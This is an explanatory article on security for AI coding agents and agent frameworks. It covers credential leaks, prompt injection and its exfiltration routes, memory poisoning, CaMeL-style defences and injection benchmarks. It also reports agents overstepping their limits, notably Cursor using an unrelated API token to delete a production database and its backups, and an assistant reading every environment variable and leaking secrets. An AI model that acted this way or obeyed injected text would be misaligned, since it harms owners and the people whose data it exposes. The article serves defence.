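Coding agents have created new places where credentials can accumulate. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the user can tell it not to ask again. Claude Code then saves the exact command in a settings file inside the project folder, according to the AI security company Lakera. If the command contains a password, so does the file, and the user may publish that file with the project.

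TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned roughly 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of those files held live credentials.

The security company Apiiro later searched public GitHub repositories and found 104,185 copies of the file, according to toolpotion's *AI 寫程式的代理人把密碼 commit 進 repo* (2026). About 1% of the copies (1,122) held at least one secret, and more than a third of these gave direct access to a database. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) also gives 1,122 as the number of files, but InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives it as the number of secrets. InfoQ adds that Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in older commits, shared settings and chat transcripts. Smith's *The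 Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) gives the overall total as 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories.

Claude Code tries to prevent this. When it first writes the file, it configures Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to ignore it. But toolpotion points out that this setting applies only on that computer. It does not protect a copy of the project on another machine, or a file that someone committed before the setting existed.

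People also type keys into the instruction files they write for agents. Radware's *The New .env* found Supabase secret keys, payment keys and database passwords in these files. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so someone who checked only the README and the setup guide would have missed it.

### Plaintext settings and backups

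An agent framework needs its owner's credentials every time it runs, so it has to store them. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* examined OpenClaw while it was briefly called Moltbot and found API keys and other credentials in plain text in its settings folder. Any program running under the owner's account could read them without attacking OpenClaw.

A key that the owner deleted through OpenClaw's interface could remain on the disk in a backup. OpenClaw kept five backups of its main settings file and overwrote the oldest only after it had made all five, so the key could stay there until enough later changes had replaced that backup. When OX Security reported the problems, Steinberger replied that the project was "a tech preview. A hobby" and invited the company to send a fix. That fairly describes how the project began, but people had already connected it to their email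 and messaging accounts.

Malware that searches for such files is common. Sonar's *Your Secrets Are Leaking to AI Coding Agents* describes a recent family that checks more than 130 file locations and 80 environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to programs). GitGuardian found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines compromised in a related attack. Most of these machines were shared build servers, so the figure does not describe a typical laptop.

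Encrypting the settings file would protect copies that leave the machine, such as backups, synchronised folders and stolen disks. It would help less against malware running under the same account as the agent, because an agent that works unattended must be able to decrypt its own keys, and the malware can often do the same.

### Logs and the agent's context window

Programmers often print values to check whether their code works. An access token printed this way in an ordinary program stays in a terminal or log file, but in an agent framework it enters the context window with the rest of the tool's output. The model provider therefore receives the token, and the agent can repeat it later.

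In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. They ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials and confirmed leaks in 520 skills, 437 through carelessness and 83 through malice. Printed output accounted for 73.5% of the careless leaks and affected 352 skills, or about 2% of the sample. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the token that opens the account and the longer-lived token that obtains new ones.

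A later study, *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer cases among all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. It confirmed that 22 skills printed a real secret and estimated that about 125 more did, for a total of 0.3%. The two studies covered different registries and used different methods. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, which can reveal secrets that never appear in the code, while Li and colleagues mostly judged from the code and did not count masked values or key names alone. The true rate probably differs between registries, but both studies found the problem in a small minority of skills.

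An agent can also put a secret into its context window without any faulty skill, by reading a file. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, reconstructed such a leak at York University in Canada from a user's report on Reddit, using dummy secrets. The leak requires no attacker and no bug in the usual sense. A user asks OpenClaw to debug a local project. The agent looks for configuration files, because many faults are there, and reads one that contains credentials. These enter the context window, and the agent may then repeat them in its reply. If the reply goes to a group chat, everyone there can read them.

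The reconstruction illustrates a path but does not measure how often agents follow it. The same researchers classified 521 weaknesses from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Exposure of sensitive information made up 18.4% of these reported weaknesses, and poor protection of credentials made up 6.7%. The researchers did not confirm that each weakness was exploitable.

In a small test, Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six projects, asked several coding agents to look around and help with the setup, and recorded everything they sent to their model providers. Every agent sent at least one secret in each project on every run. The request gave the agents a clear reason to open configuration files, so other tasks might expose fewer secrets.

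In November 2026, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding assistant had leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system during a routine code review. When it could not find its configuration file, it read all the variables on the computer instead. It had read entire configuration files repeatedly across ten sessions. A conventional program would have stopped with an error at the missing file, but an agent keeps looking for another way to finish, much as Steinberger's agent did with his voice message.

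The assistant admitted the leak, but a model's account of its own actions can be wrong, so the owner should reconstruct the leak from the record of tool calls. The repository may not help much. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* notes that an agent can leak the same secret in four ways during one task, and only one of them leaves a trace in the repository.

### Making an inventory and scanning

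The work of closing these routes starts with a list of every credential that the framework can reach. For each one, the list should give the service it opens, what it allows, where copies are stored, when it expires and how to cancel it. The places to search include:

- the files that the website sends to browsers;
- the repository, its older commits and its copies elsewhere;
- settings files, their backups and environment variables;
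- the agent's instruction files, saved permissions, memory and chat transcripts;
- logs, and messages in workplace chat.

Chat is easy to forget. GitGuardian found that 28% of incidents arose entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as chat and project trackers.

An inventory made from memory will miss forgotten keys. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential error while working for the software company PocketOS. GitGuardian's *AI Agents Security for Developers* recounts that Cursor found an API token in an unrelated file, used it, and deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. To find keys missing from the inventory, the developer should compare it with the active keys shown on each service's account page.

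A secret scanner then searches the files for strings that look like credentials. It works best on keys with a fixed prefix or format, and does badly on secrets inside longer commands and on ordinary passwords, which can look like anything. When Apiiro ran the popular scanner Gitleaks on the 1,122 settings files that contained a secret, it flagged only 564, according to toolpotion. GitHub's Push Protection blocks uploads that contain a recognisable key, but GitGuardian reports that keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to get through.

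Scanners produce false alarms as well. In the ClawHub study, an automated search flagged 433 skills that seemed to print a credential, but Li and colleagues found a real secret in only 22 of them. The search also missed leaks: in a sample of 100 skills it had flagged with no sign of a credential near the print command, six leaked one. In five of those six, the program read the secret in a different function or file from the one that printed it.

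A clean scan therefore proves little until someone has tested the scanner. The developer can plant a harmless fake secret in each kind of place on the list, including an old commit and a saved command, and run the scan again. Any place where the scanner misses the fake secret needs a custom rule or a manual search.

### Testing access as a stranger

Scanning cannot show whether a publishable key is safe, because that depends on rules in the database. The developer has to test those rules from outside, on their own system and preferably on a copy of it, since some of the tests change data.

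The test needs two ordinary accounts and a session with no login. It must use only the publishable key, because a test with the secret key or from an administrator's page bypasses the rules and can't show whether they work. For every table, the developer tries to read, add, change and delete a row, first without logging in and then as one user acting on the other's data. The results should match a written list of what each kind of visitor may do. At Moltbook, the only entry for strangers would have been reading posts.

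An unprotected table with no rows can return the same empty result as a protected one, so the developer should first put a dummy row in each table. An error message after an attempted change is not conclusive, so the developer should check from an administrator's account whether the row changed. If a stranger can read or alter the dummy row, the rule has failed.

The test covers only the tables and routes on the developer's list. Moltbook's database accepted queries through two interfaces, and Wiz used the second to find the table with 29,631 addresses. The developer should generate the list from the database itself and rerun the test whenever an agent adds a table. A pass doesn't rule out earlier exposure, so if a table was ever open, the developer has to treat every credential in it as stolen.

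### Revoking and replacing keys

Removing a leaked key from a file does not stop it from working. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of those projects. Only the service that issued a key can make every copy useless, by refusing to accept the key.

Many owners never ask for that. GitGuardian retested secrets that were valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked four years later. The company attributes this to teams' fear of breaking a running system. Sonar cites a Verizon report in which the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository was 94 days. An attacker needs far less time, and toolpotion mentions a case, described by the research group Unit 42, in which a leaked key was up for resale within minutes.

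If there is no sign of a leak, the owner can avoid an outage by creating a new key, switching every program to it and then cancelling the old one. If the key has been public, the owner should cancel it first and accept the outage. NHI Mgmt Group, which specialises in the credentials that programs use, advises owners to also cancel any tokens or sessions derived from the exposed key, because these may still work after the key is cancelled. It also recommends searching prompt logs and agent records for copies of the key.

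After replacing a leaked key, the owner should make one harmless request with the old key to confirm that the service rejects it. If a program stops working because it was still using the old key, the inventory missed a copy. The owner also needs to check the service's access log for the period of the leak, because replacing the key cannot undo what an intruder has already done, such as reading mail or creating a new key.

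The new key should not be stored in the place that leaked the old one. An owner who replaced a key in OpenClaw's early settings file, for instance, would have had the new key in plain text and the old one in the backups. OX Security sensibly advised users to delete the backups by hand, but cancelling the old key matters more.

### Short lifetimes and credential brokers

A credential that expires after fifteen minutes is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts for years. Long-lived secrets made up 60% of the policy breaches that GitGuardian recorded among organisations. Many services can issue temporary tokens for a single task. These suit agents well, because a token recorded in an agent's transcript may stay on disk long after the task is over.

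But short token lifetimes do not prevent fast damage, and the agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds to do its damage. They also do not help if a longer-lived renewal token leaks too, as happened in the Google Workspace skill. Each token's permissions therefore matter as much as its lifetime. One OpenClaw user quoted by Akhond and colleagues suggests giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only create pull requests. The owner can check that a token expires by saving it and trying it again after its expiry date. A more common failure is that renewal breaks and somebody puts in a permanent key to get the agent running. The next comparison with the service's account page should reveal that key.

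The strongest protection is to keep the key away from the agent entirely. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* argues for this because a coding agent normally runs with all of its user's credentials, and nothing checks the model's commands before the shell runs them. Docker sells a sandbox for this purpose, but the advice applies with or without it.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key and makes requests for the agent. Suppose the agent wants to open a pull request on GitHub:

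1. The agent sends the broker the contents of the pull request, without a key.
2. The broker checks that this agent may perform this action on this repository.
3. It adds the key and sends the request to GitHub's address, which the owner has fixed in advance.
4. It removes any credentials from GitHub's answer and passes the rest to the agent.

The key never enters the context window, so the agent cannot repeat it in a chat or commit it to a repository, whatever text it has read. The broker must attach the key only to requests for approved addresses, because otherwise an attacker could obtain it by persuading the agent to send a request to the attacker's server. The broker must also restrict which actions it allows, because a misled agent could delete the repository without ever seeing the key.

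The broker must also run under a different user account or on a different machine. Otherwise the agent can read the key from the broker's files. To test this, the owner can put a fake key in the broker and ask the agent to read every file and variable it can reach. The owner then searches the complete record of the run, including tool results, for the fake key. If it appears, the agent can obtain keys held by the broker.

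A broker covers only the services the owner has connected to it. Agents often work where other keys are left in files or variables, and they can still reach those. NHI Mgmt Group warns that controls of this kind tend to break down in shared development environments and automated build systems, where an agent touches too many systems too quickly for people to contain a leak by hand. The broker also concentrates risk, because anyone who breaks into it can use every key it holds. Its code should therefore be short enough for a person to read in full, and it is a poor candidate for vibe coding.

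## Why agents lack protections that ordinary programs have

A credential broker hides a key from an agent, but a misled agent can still use the key through the broker. The broker can't distinguish a request that reflects the owner's wishes from one prompted by a sentence on a web page. Ordinary programs have this problem less often because operating systems and browsers keep instructions, users and websites apart. Agent frameworks have few equivalent protections.

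### An agent compared with an operating system

An operating system has to stay secure even when someone tricks a user into opening a malicious file. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent framework should treat its model like a user whom anyone might trick. The framework then takes the place of the kernel, the core part of an operating system that checks each program's requests for files and network connections. The table compares five common protections with what an OpenClaw-style agent has instead.

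| Protection | Ordinary computer | Agent framework |
|---|---|---|
| Code apart from data | The processor refuses to run the contents of memory reserved for data | Instructions and data share one context window |
| Separate processes and users | Each program has its own memory, and each user has their own files | Tools share one context window, and one person's session may be open to another person |
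| Permissions per application | A phone app can use the camera only if the owner agrees | A skill can usually use whatever the agent can use |
| Separate websites | The browser stops one site's code from reading another site's pages | Text from websites, files and emails mixes freely |
| Logs of who asked for what | The system records which account took an action, in files that ordinary programs cannot rewrite | The log records the tool call but not whose text led to it, and the agent can often change the log |

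Pirch and colleagues tested how much these gaps matter in four frameworks: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a security-focused alternative; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small core; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container. They tried 16 attacks up to three times each, either by messaging the agent or by installing a skill. All 16 worked on OpenClaw in its default configuration. Eleven worked on NemoClaw, seven on Nanobot and seven on IronClaw. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw.

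Two attacks worked on all four frameworks. In one, a person with permission to message the agent got it to reveal a secret that another user had told it. An operating system would normally refuse such a request because the secret belongs to a different account. In the other, the agent sent an unsolicited message to a third person at the attacker's request. OpenClaw also has a setting that puts everyone's direct messages into one session. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* describes this as fine for a single owner but not for a shared inbox.

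Permissions are similarly coarse. IronClaw has only four permissions for its sandboxed tools. GitLab's *Sandboxed session spawn could expose the real workspace path to child prompts* (2026) restates that OpenClaw trusts installed plugins by design. These plugins run inside the gateway's own process. In three of the four frameworks, a person messaging the agent could have it delete log entries.

These tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With the stronger GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, though the researchers did not adapt their prompts to get past the model's refusals. On IronClaw, six of the original seven still worked. A stronger model therefore refuses some requests that the framework should have blocked, but it does not replace the missing protections.

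### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because language models do not separate code from data. Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, and the page's author has included an instruction for any AI that reads it to end its summary with a line about tulips. A word-counting program would only count the words in that instruction. A language model might follow it, and the page's author, not the owner, would then have decided part of the output. A line about tulips is harmless, but the author could instead have told an agent with an email account to send a message.

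Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which programmers can prevent because a database can accept a query and a visitor's text separately. A language model has no such separation. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" before it reaches the model, and that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its origin.

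He also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. A developer who confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker, when the victims are the developer's own users.

Developers have tried to recreate the separation between instructions and data within the text itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. One marks or encodes untrusted text to show its origin, and the other repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text. Both can help, but how well they work still depends on how the model responds to text.

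A framework can make matters worse by moving data into a more trusted position. OpenClaw used to insert the name of its working folder into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window, without cleaning it. According to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), a folder name with hidden formatting characters could therefore add instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues found similar flaws in the handling of Slack channel descriptions, error-log headers and link names. The developers had treated all of these as information and had not considered that someone might put instructions in them.

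### Why a policy check does not catch it

Many frameworks check each tool call against a policy before carrying it out. Suppose the owner has allowed the agent to read files and send email, and an injected instruction leads the model to email a tax return to a stranger. The framework receives a correctly formed request to send an email with an attachment, which the agent has permission to do. The request would have the same form if the owner had asked the agent to send the tax return to an accountant.

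The policy can check what a request contains but not why it was made. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that a framework has no basis for distinguishing such a call from one the owner intended. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

Policy checks are still useful. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the email to the stranger, and limits on commands and files reduce the damage from other attacks. But the attacker may be an approved recipient, such as a customer whose message contained the injected instruction. To catch that case, the check needs a record of whose text determined the recipient and the attachment, and the tool call doesn't contain one.

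### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's best-known argument avoids the question of whether anyone can detect an injection. He says that an agent is open to data theft if it combines three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to send data out.

The attacker writes text instructing the model to find private data and send it out. This particular theft works only if the agent can read private data, receive the attacker's text and send data out. An OpenClaw agent connected to an email account can do all three through that account alone, since it contains private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail.

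Access to private data is necessary for theft, but an injected instruction could do other harm without it, such as deleting files or spending money. The scenarios in a public prompt injection contest run by the company Gray Swan include data destruction and unintended payments as well as theft, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An agent that meets only two of Willison's conditions may therefore still be unsafe.

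Untrusted content is hard to avoid because it can arrive through people the owner trusts. In one attack on the workplace software Notion, a PDF contained an instruction in white text on a white background. A user who asked Notion's agent to summarise the file would have given it the attacker's instruction.

The outgoing channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove, according to Willison, but it's also easy to overlook one. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* collects several examples from 2026:

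- Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site on which the agent's choice of links spelled out the user's name, one letter at a time. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.
- Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could contact only approved sites, but one of these was Anthropic's own file service. An attacker could have the agent upload the owner's files there, into the attacker's account.
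- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The email could contain images from an outside server, so opening it could send data to that server.

Anyone restricting outgoing data therefore has to cover web requests, links and images, and consider who can collect data from each approved site.

The argument also assumes that the model will obey the injected text. In June 2025 Willison thought there was "a very good chance" it would. The latest models obey much less often, so this premise has weakened the most. Willison replies that even 99% protection is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

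### Persistent memory as a fourth condition

In January 2026, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* proposed persistent memory as a fourth condition. OpenClaw stored text from websites, commands from the owner and output from skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. An instruction in a forwarded message could therefore enter the memory one week and take effect the next. An attacker could also split the instruction into harmless-looking pieces for the agent to combine later.

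Pirch and colleagues showed that this memory was easy to alter. A malicious skill overwrote it in OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, but the attack did not apply to IronClaw. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, that poisoned memory can keep influencing an agent long after the web page or message that poisoned it has disappeared.

However, memory differs from the other three conditions in that it changes the timing of an attack. An agent that meets the other three is open to theft even without memory, and adding memory to an agent with no outgoing channel does not create one. But an agent with memory might read an attacker's page on Monday, when it has no access to email, and act on it on Friday, when it does. Anyone applying Willison's test to such an agent should therefore count everything it has read since someone last cleared its memory, not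 just the current conversation.

### A planner that never reads untrusted text

In 2023, Willison proposed a way to restore the separation between instructions and data. His design uses a planner model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, develops this idea by having the planner write a short program.

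Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the owner wants to send Bob a message about a meeting at 3 pm, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

1. The planner reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send him the message.
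2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the program, reads the channel. It stores the messages without showing them to the planner.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which returns an email address.
4. The interpreter inserts this address into the final step and sends the message.

Suppose someone posts an instruction in the channel to forward all of the owner's files. The instruction doesn't affect the plan, because the planner finished the program before anything read the channel. It may still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't call a tool.

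The attacker can still influence the data. A misleading post might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the interpreter would then send the message to the wrong person. The two-model design fixes which actions can happen and in what order, but it does not protect the values those actions use, a distinction that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes.

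It also rules out some useful tasks. If the owner says "do what this email asks", the necessary steps are in the untrusted text, which the planner is not allowed to read. In a related design called Fides, the planner produces one step at a time, but it has the same limitation because it can't see the tools' output.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL protects the values by labeling each one with where it came from and who may read it. When the program combines several values, the result inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

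In the example, the address would carry a label showing that it came from the chat channel. A policy could forbid sending messages to any address from an untrusted source, which would block the attacker's substitution. The same policy would also block the correct address if Bob had posted it in the channel himself, so the owner would have to supply the address or adopt a looser policy. Labels supply the source information that the policy check lacked earlier, but someone still has to decide which sources to trust for which purpose.

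The labels can also miss information that leaks through a choice. Suppose a program sets a reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't mention one, the program leaves the reply and its label unchanged, even though "no" now reveals that the email doesn't mention a merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL's tracking. In November, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that labels that follow data but not choices fail to protect some plans.

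CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built as an addition to CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps every path that execution could take and tests rules against all of them. One rule might require approval from the incident team before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL's own policies would detect a missing approval only when the agent reached that step, after it had done the earlier work. CaMeLoT finds the offending path in advance and returns it to the planner, which can add the approval. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It leaves rules about specific values to CaMeL's checks during execution.

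### Results for security and completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and completed a comparable number of tasks. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the test to teams in which one agent assigns work to several specialist agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup.

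| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

(Flash Lite's low rate without CaMeL is probably not a sign of resistance, since the model completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks and may have failed at the attackers' tasks too.)

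The few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a team of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents handled the instruction safely as data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

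Multi-CaMeL prevents this by splitting each request between agents into instructions and data. Its interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions.

The separation reduces the number of tasks that agents complete. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the program before seeing any results, so it could not add a step when a result showed that one was necessary.

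The researchers ran CaMeL without any label policies, so the figures measure only the effect of separating planning from untrusted text. They would probably be different with policies that also block suspicious values. No measured attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and adding CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks. The case for using it with such a model therefore depends on attacks that the benchmark does not include.

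### Never allowing all three conditions at once

A simpler approach is to build Willison's argument into the framework as a rule. The Agents Rule of Two, a 2025 proposal that he has reviewed, lets an agent meet two such conditions but not all three. A framework can enforce a rule like this in ordinary code, without relying on the model:

1. When a tool returns private data, mark the session as private.
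2. When text from an outsider enters the context window, mark the session as exposed.
3. Once a session has both marks, refuse every tool call that could send data out.
4. Save the marks with anything that the agent writes to memory, so that a later session inherits them.

This is a coarse version of CaMeL's labels, with one label for the whole session instead of one for each value. It's much easier to build and check, but it blocks more actions. For example, an agent that reads a customer's email and looks up the customer's order could no longer send a reply.

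OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released for ChatGPT in June 2026, similarly removes much of the outgoing channel by limiting network requests, but an injected instruction can still make an answer wrong. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said the mode lacks some functionality and is not meant for everyone.

Frameworks often make an exception when the owner approves an action, but people often fail to refuse dangerous ones. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Requests for such approval should therefore be rare and should show exactly what data the agent would send and where.

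### Training models to resist injection

Model companies also train their models to ignore instructions in untrusted text. This requires no work from framework developers and still lets the agent change its plan as it works. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, and says the finding also applies to Fable 5.

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios on Claude Code in 720 attempts. None succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. This is strong evidence, although it applies to the models and auto mode in combination. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with about 4% of possible attacks succeeding. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could recognise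 a normal-looking instruction to install a malicious package.

Other tests found much higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. It tested models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so this average does not describe the newest models. It is more relevant to a framework such as OpenClaw that lets its owner choose a cheap or old model.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model, but the effect of repetition is not specific to it. If each attempt has an independent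 chance of one in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Fixed benchmarks also can't measure how a model handles an attacker who studies its refusals and adapts. Gray Swan's contest tests this better, because its participants search for new attacks on current models. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition reported in March 2026, in which at least some attacks succeeded against every frontier model. For this reason, they warn against reading GPT-5.5's 0.0% as general immunity.

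Training therefore makes sense as an addition to structural limits. A well-trained model may be enough for an agent that drafts text for its owner to check. But a low failure rate per attempt is not enough for an agent that strangers can message all day and that holds the credentials to a bank account. In that case, it is reasonable to accept a firm limit even if it prevents the agent from completing some tasks.

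OpenClaw became notorious in early 2026 for its scores on ZeroLeaks, a tool that tries to extract an agent's hidden instructions and inject new ones, then rates the agent out of 100. The developer Lucas Valbuena ran the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*, OpenClaw scored 2 with Gemini 3 Pro, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5. With Gemini, 91% of the injections and 84% of the extraction attempts succeeded. The article does not give the number of attempts or the scoring formula. Changing the model raised the score from 2 to 39, so the score measured the model at least as much as the framework.

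### How OpenClaw marks messages between agents

OpenClaw has adopted a small part of the labelling approach. It stored messages between agents as if a user had written them, because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant. Suppose one agent reads web pages and can message another that manages the owner's calendar. A web page containing injected instructions could lead the web agent to tell the calendar agent to cancel tomorrow's meetings, and the calendar agent would receive this as the owner's instruction.

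GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity and describes the repair in version 2026.2.13. A message about the calendar now goes through these steps:

1. When the web agent sends the message, OpenClaw attaches a mark that gives its origin as another session. The other two possible origins are an outside user and the system itself.
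2. OpenClaw stores the mark beside the message. The message still counts as a user's turn, so that it works with every model provider.
3. When OpenClaw builds the calendar agent's context window, it adds a short note that the message came from another session.
4. The code that writes long-term memory skips the message, so it can't reappear later as something the owner said.

The model may ignore the note in the context window and cancel the meetings anyway. The stored mark is more useful because ordinary code can act on it, as the memory code now does. A stricter framework could also refuse to delete calendar entries when the latest instruction came from another agent.

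Suwansathit and colleagues recommend marking every piece of text that enters the context window and using these marks to decide which tool calls to allow. This would be a clear improvement, but it has a problem that CaMeL avoids. Once a single model has read text from several sources, the framework can't tell which one led to a tool call. To be safe, it would have to treat the call as coming from the least trusted source in the window.

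The marks also have to be correct on every route into the agent. In April 2026, two months after this repair, Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125275 Trust Boundary Violation in OpenClaw* (2026) described a similar mistake in another part of the program, where OpenClaw had treated the output of background commands as trusted system events. A developer can look for such gaps by sending a different harmless phrase through each route, including command output and messages from other agents, and checking which origin the framework recorded for each.

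## Checking every way into an agent framework

Sending a test phrase through every route into an agent works only if the developer knows all the routes, and a framework usually has more than its owner realizes. Besides the chat apps, outside data can arrive through the framework's management page, the network port behind that page, installed skills, the model provider's replies and messages from other agents. Suwansathit and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on where these routes fail. They took 470 OpenClaw advisories that researchers filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026, and sorted them by the part of the framework that contained the flaw.

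### Ten surfaces and their advisories

| Surface | What it handles | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | Requests from the management page, apps and other parts of the framework | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Messages from chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decisions about which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | The model's requests to use tools | 69 | 14.7% |
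| Container boundary | The sandbox around commands | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Extensions from third parties | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | All the text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | The owner's files, shell and network | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | Replies from the model | 2 | 0.4% |
| Other agents | Messages between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The gateway also had the most severe flaws, with seven critical and 47 high-severity advisories. In February, when the researchers had 190 advisories, the command policy had the most, with 46, followed by the gateway and tool dispatch with 40 each and the channels with 35. Several detailed passages of the study still count only the February set, so it gives both 35 and 119 as the number of channel advisories.

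Outside data enters through six of the ten surfaces, which account for 282 advisories. The other four are the command policy, tool dispatch, the container boundary and the host system. These are inner barriers, which an outsider's text normally reaches only after entering elsewhere. They account for 188 advisories and are covered in "Limiting what an agent can run, read and reach".

### Listing and ranking the entry points

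A developer can turn these categories into a list for a particular framework in four steps:

1. Generate the list from the code and the running program, not from memory. It should include open network ports, web routes, enabled message adapters, scheduled jobs, and every tool that fetches text from outside.
2. Switch off whatever nobody uses. An adapter that is off needs no further checks until someone turns it on again.
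3. For each remaining entry, write down who can reach it, how the framework establishes who they are, and the worst thing that a successful request could lead to.
4. Put the entries that strangers can reach and that lead to commands or credentials at the top. Use the advisory counts only to decide between entries that are otherwise equal.

Suppose an agent takes orders from its owner on Telegram, reads the owner's email, and has a management page that only the owner's computer can open. A reviewer should check email first, because anyone can send it and the text reaches the model without a check on the sender. Telegram comes next. Anyone can message the agent's account there too, but the adapter checks the sender first. The management page also needs an early check because it controls everything else, even though it looks closed to outsiders.

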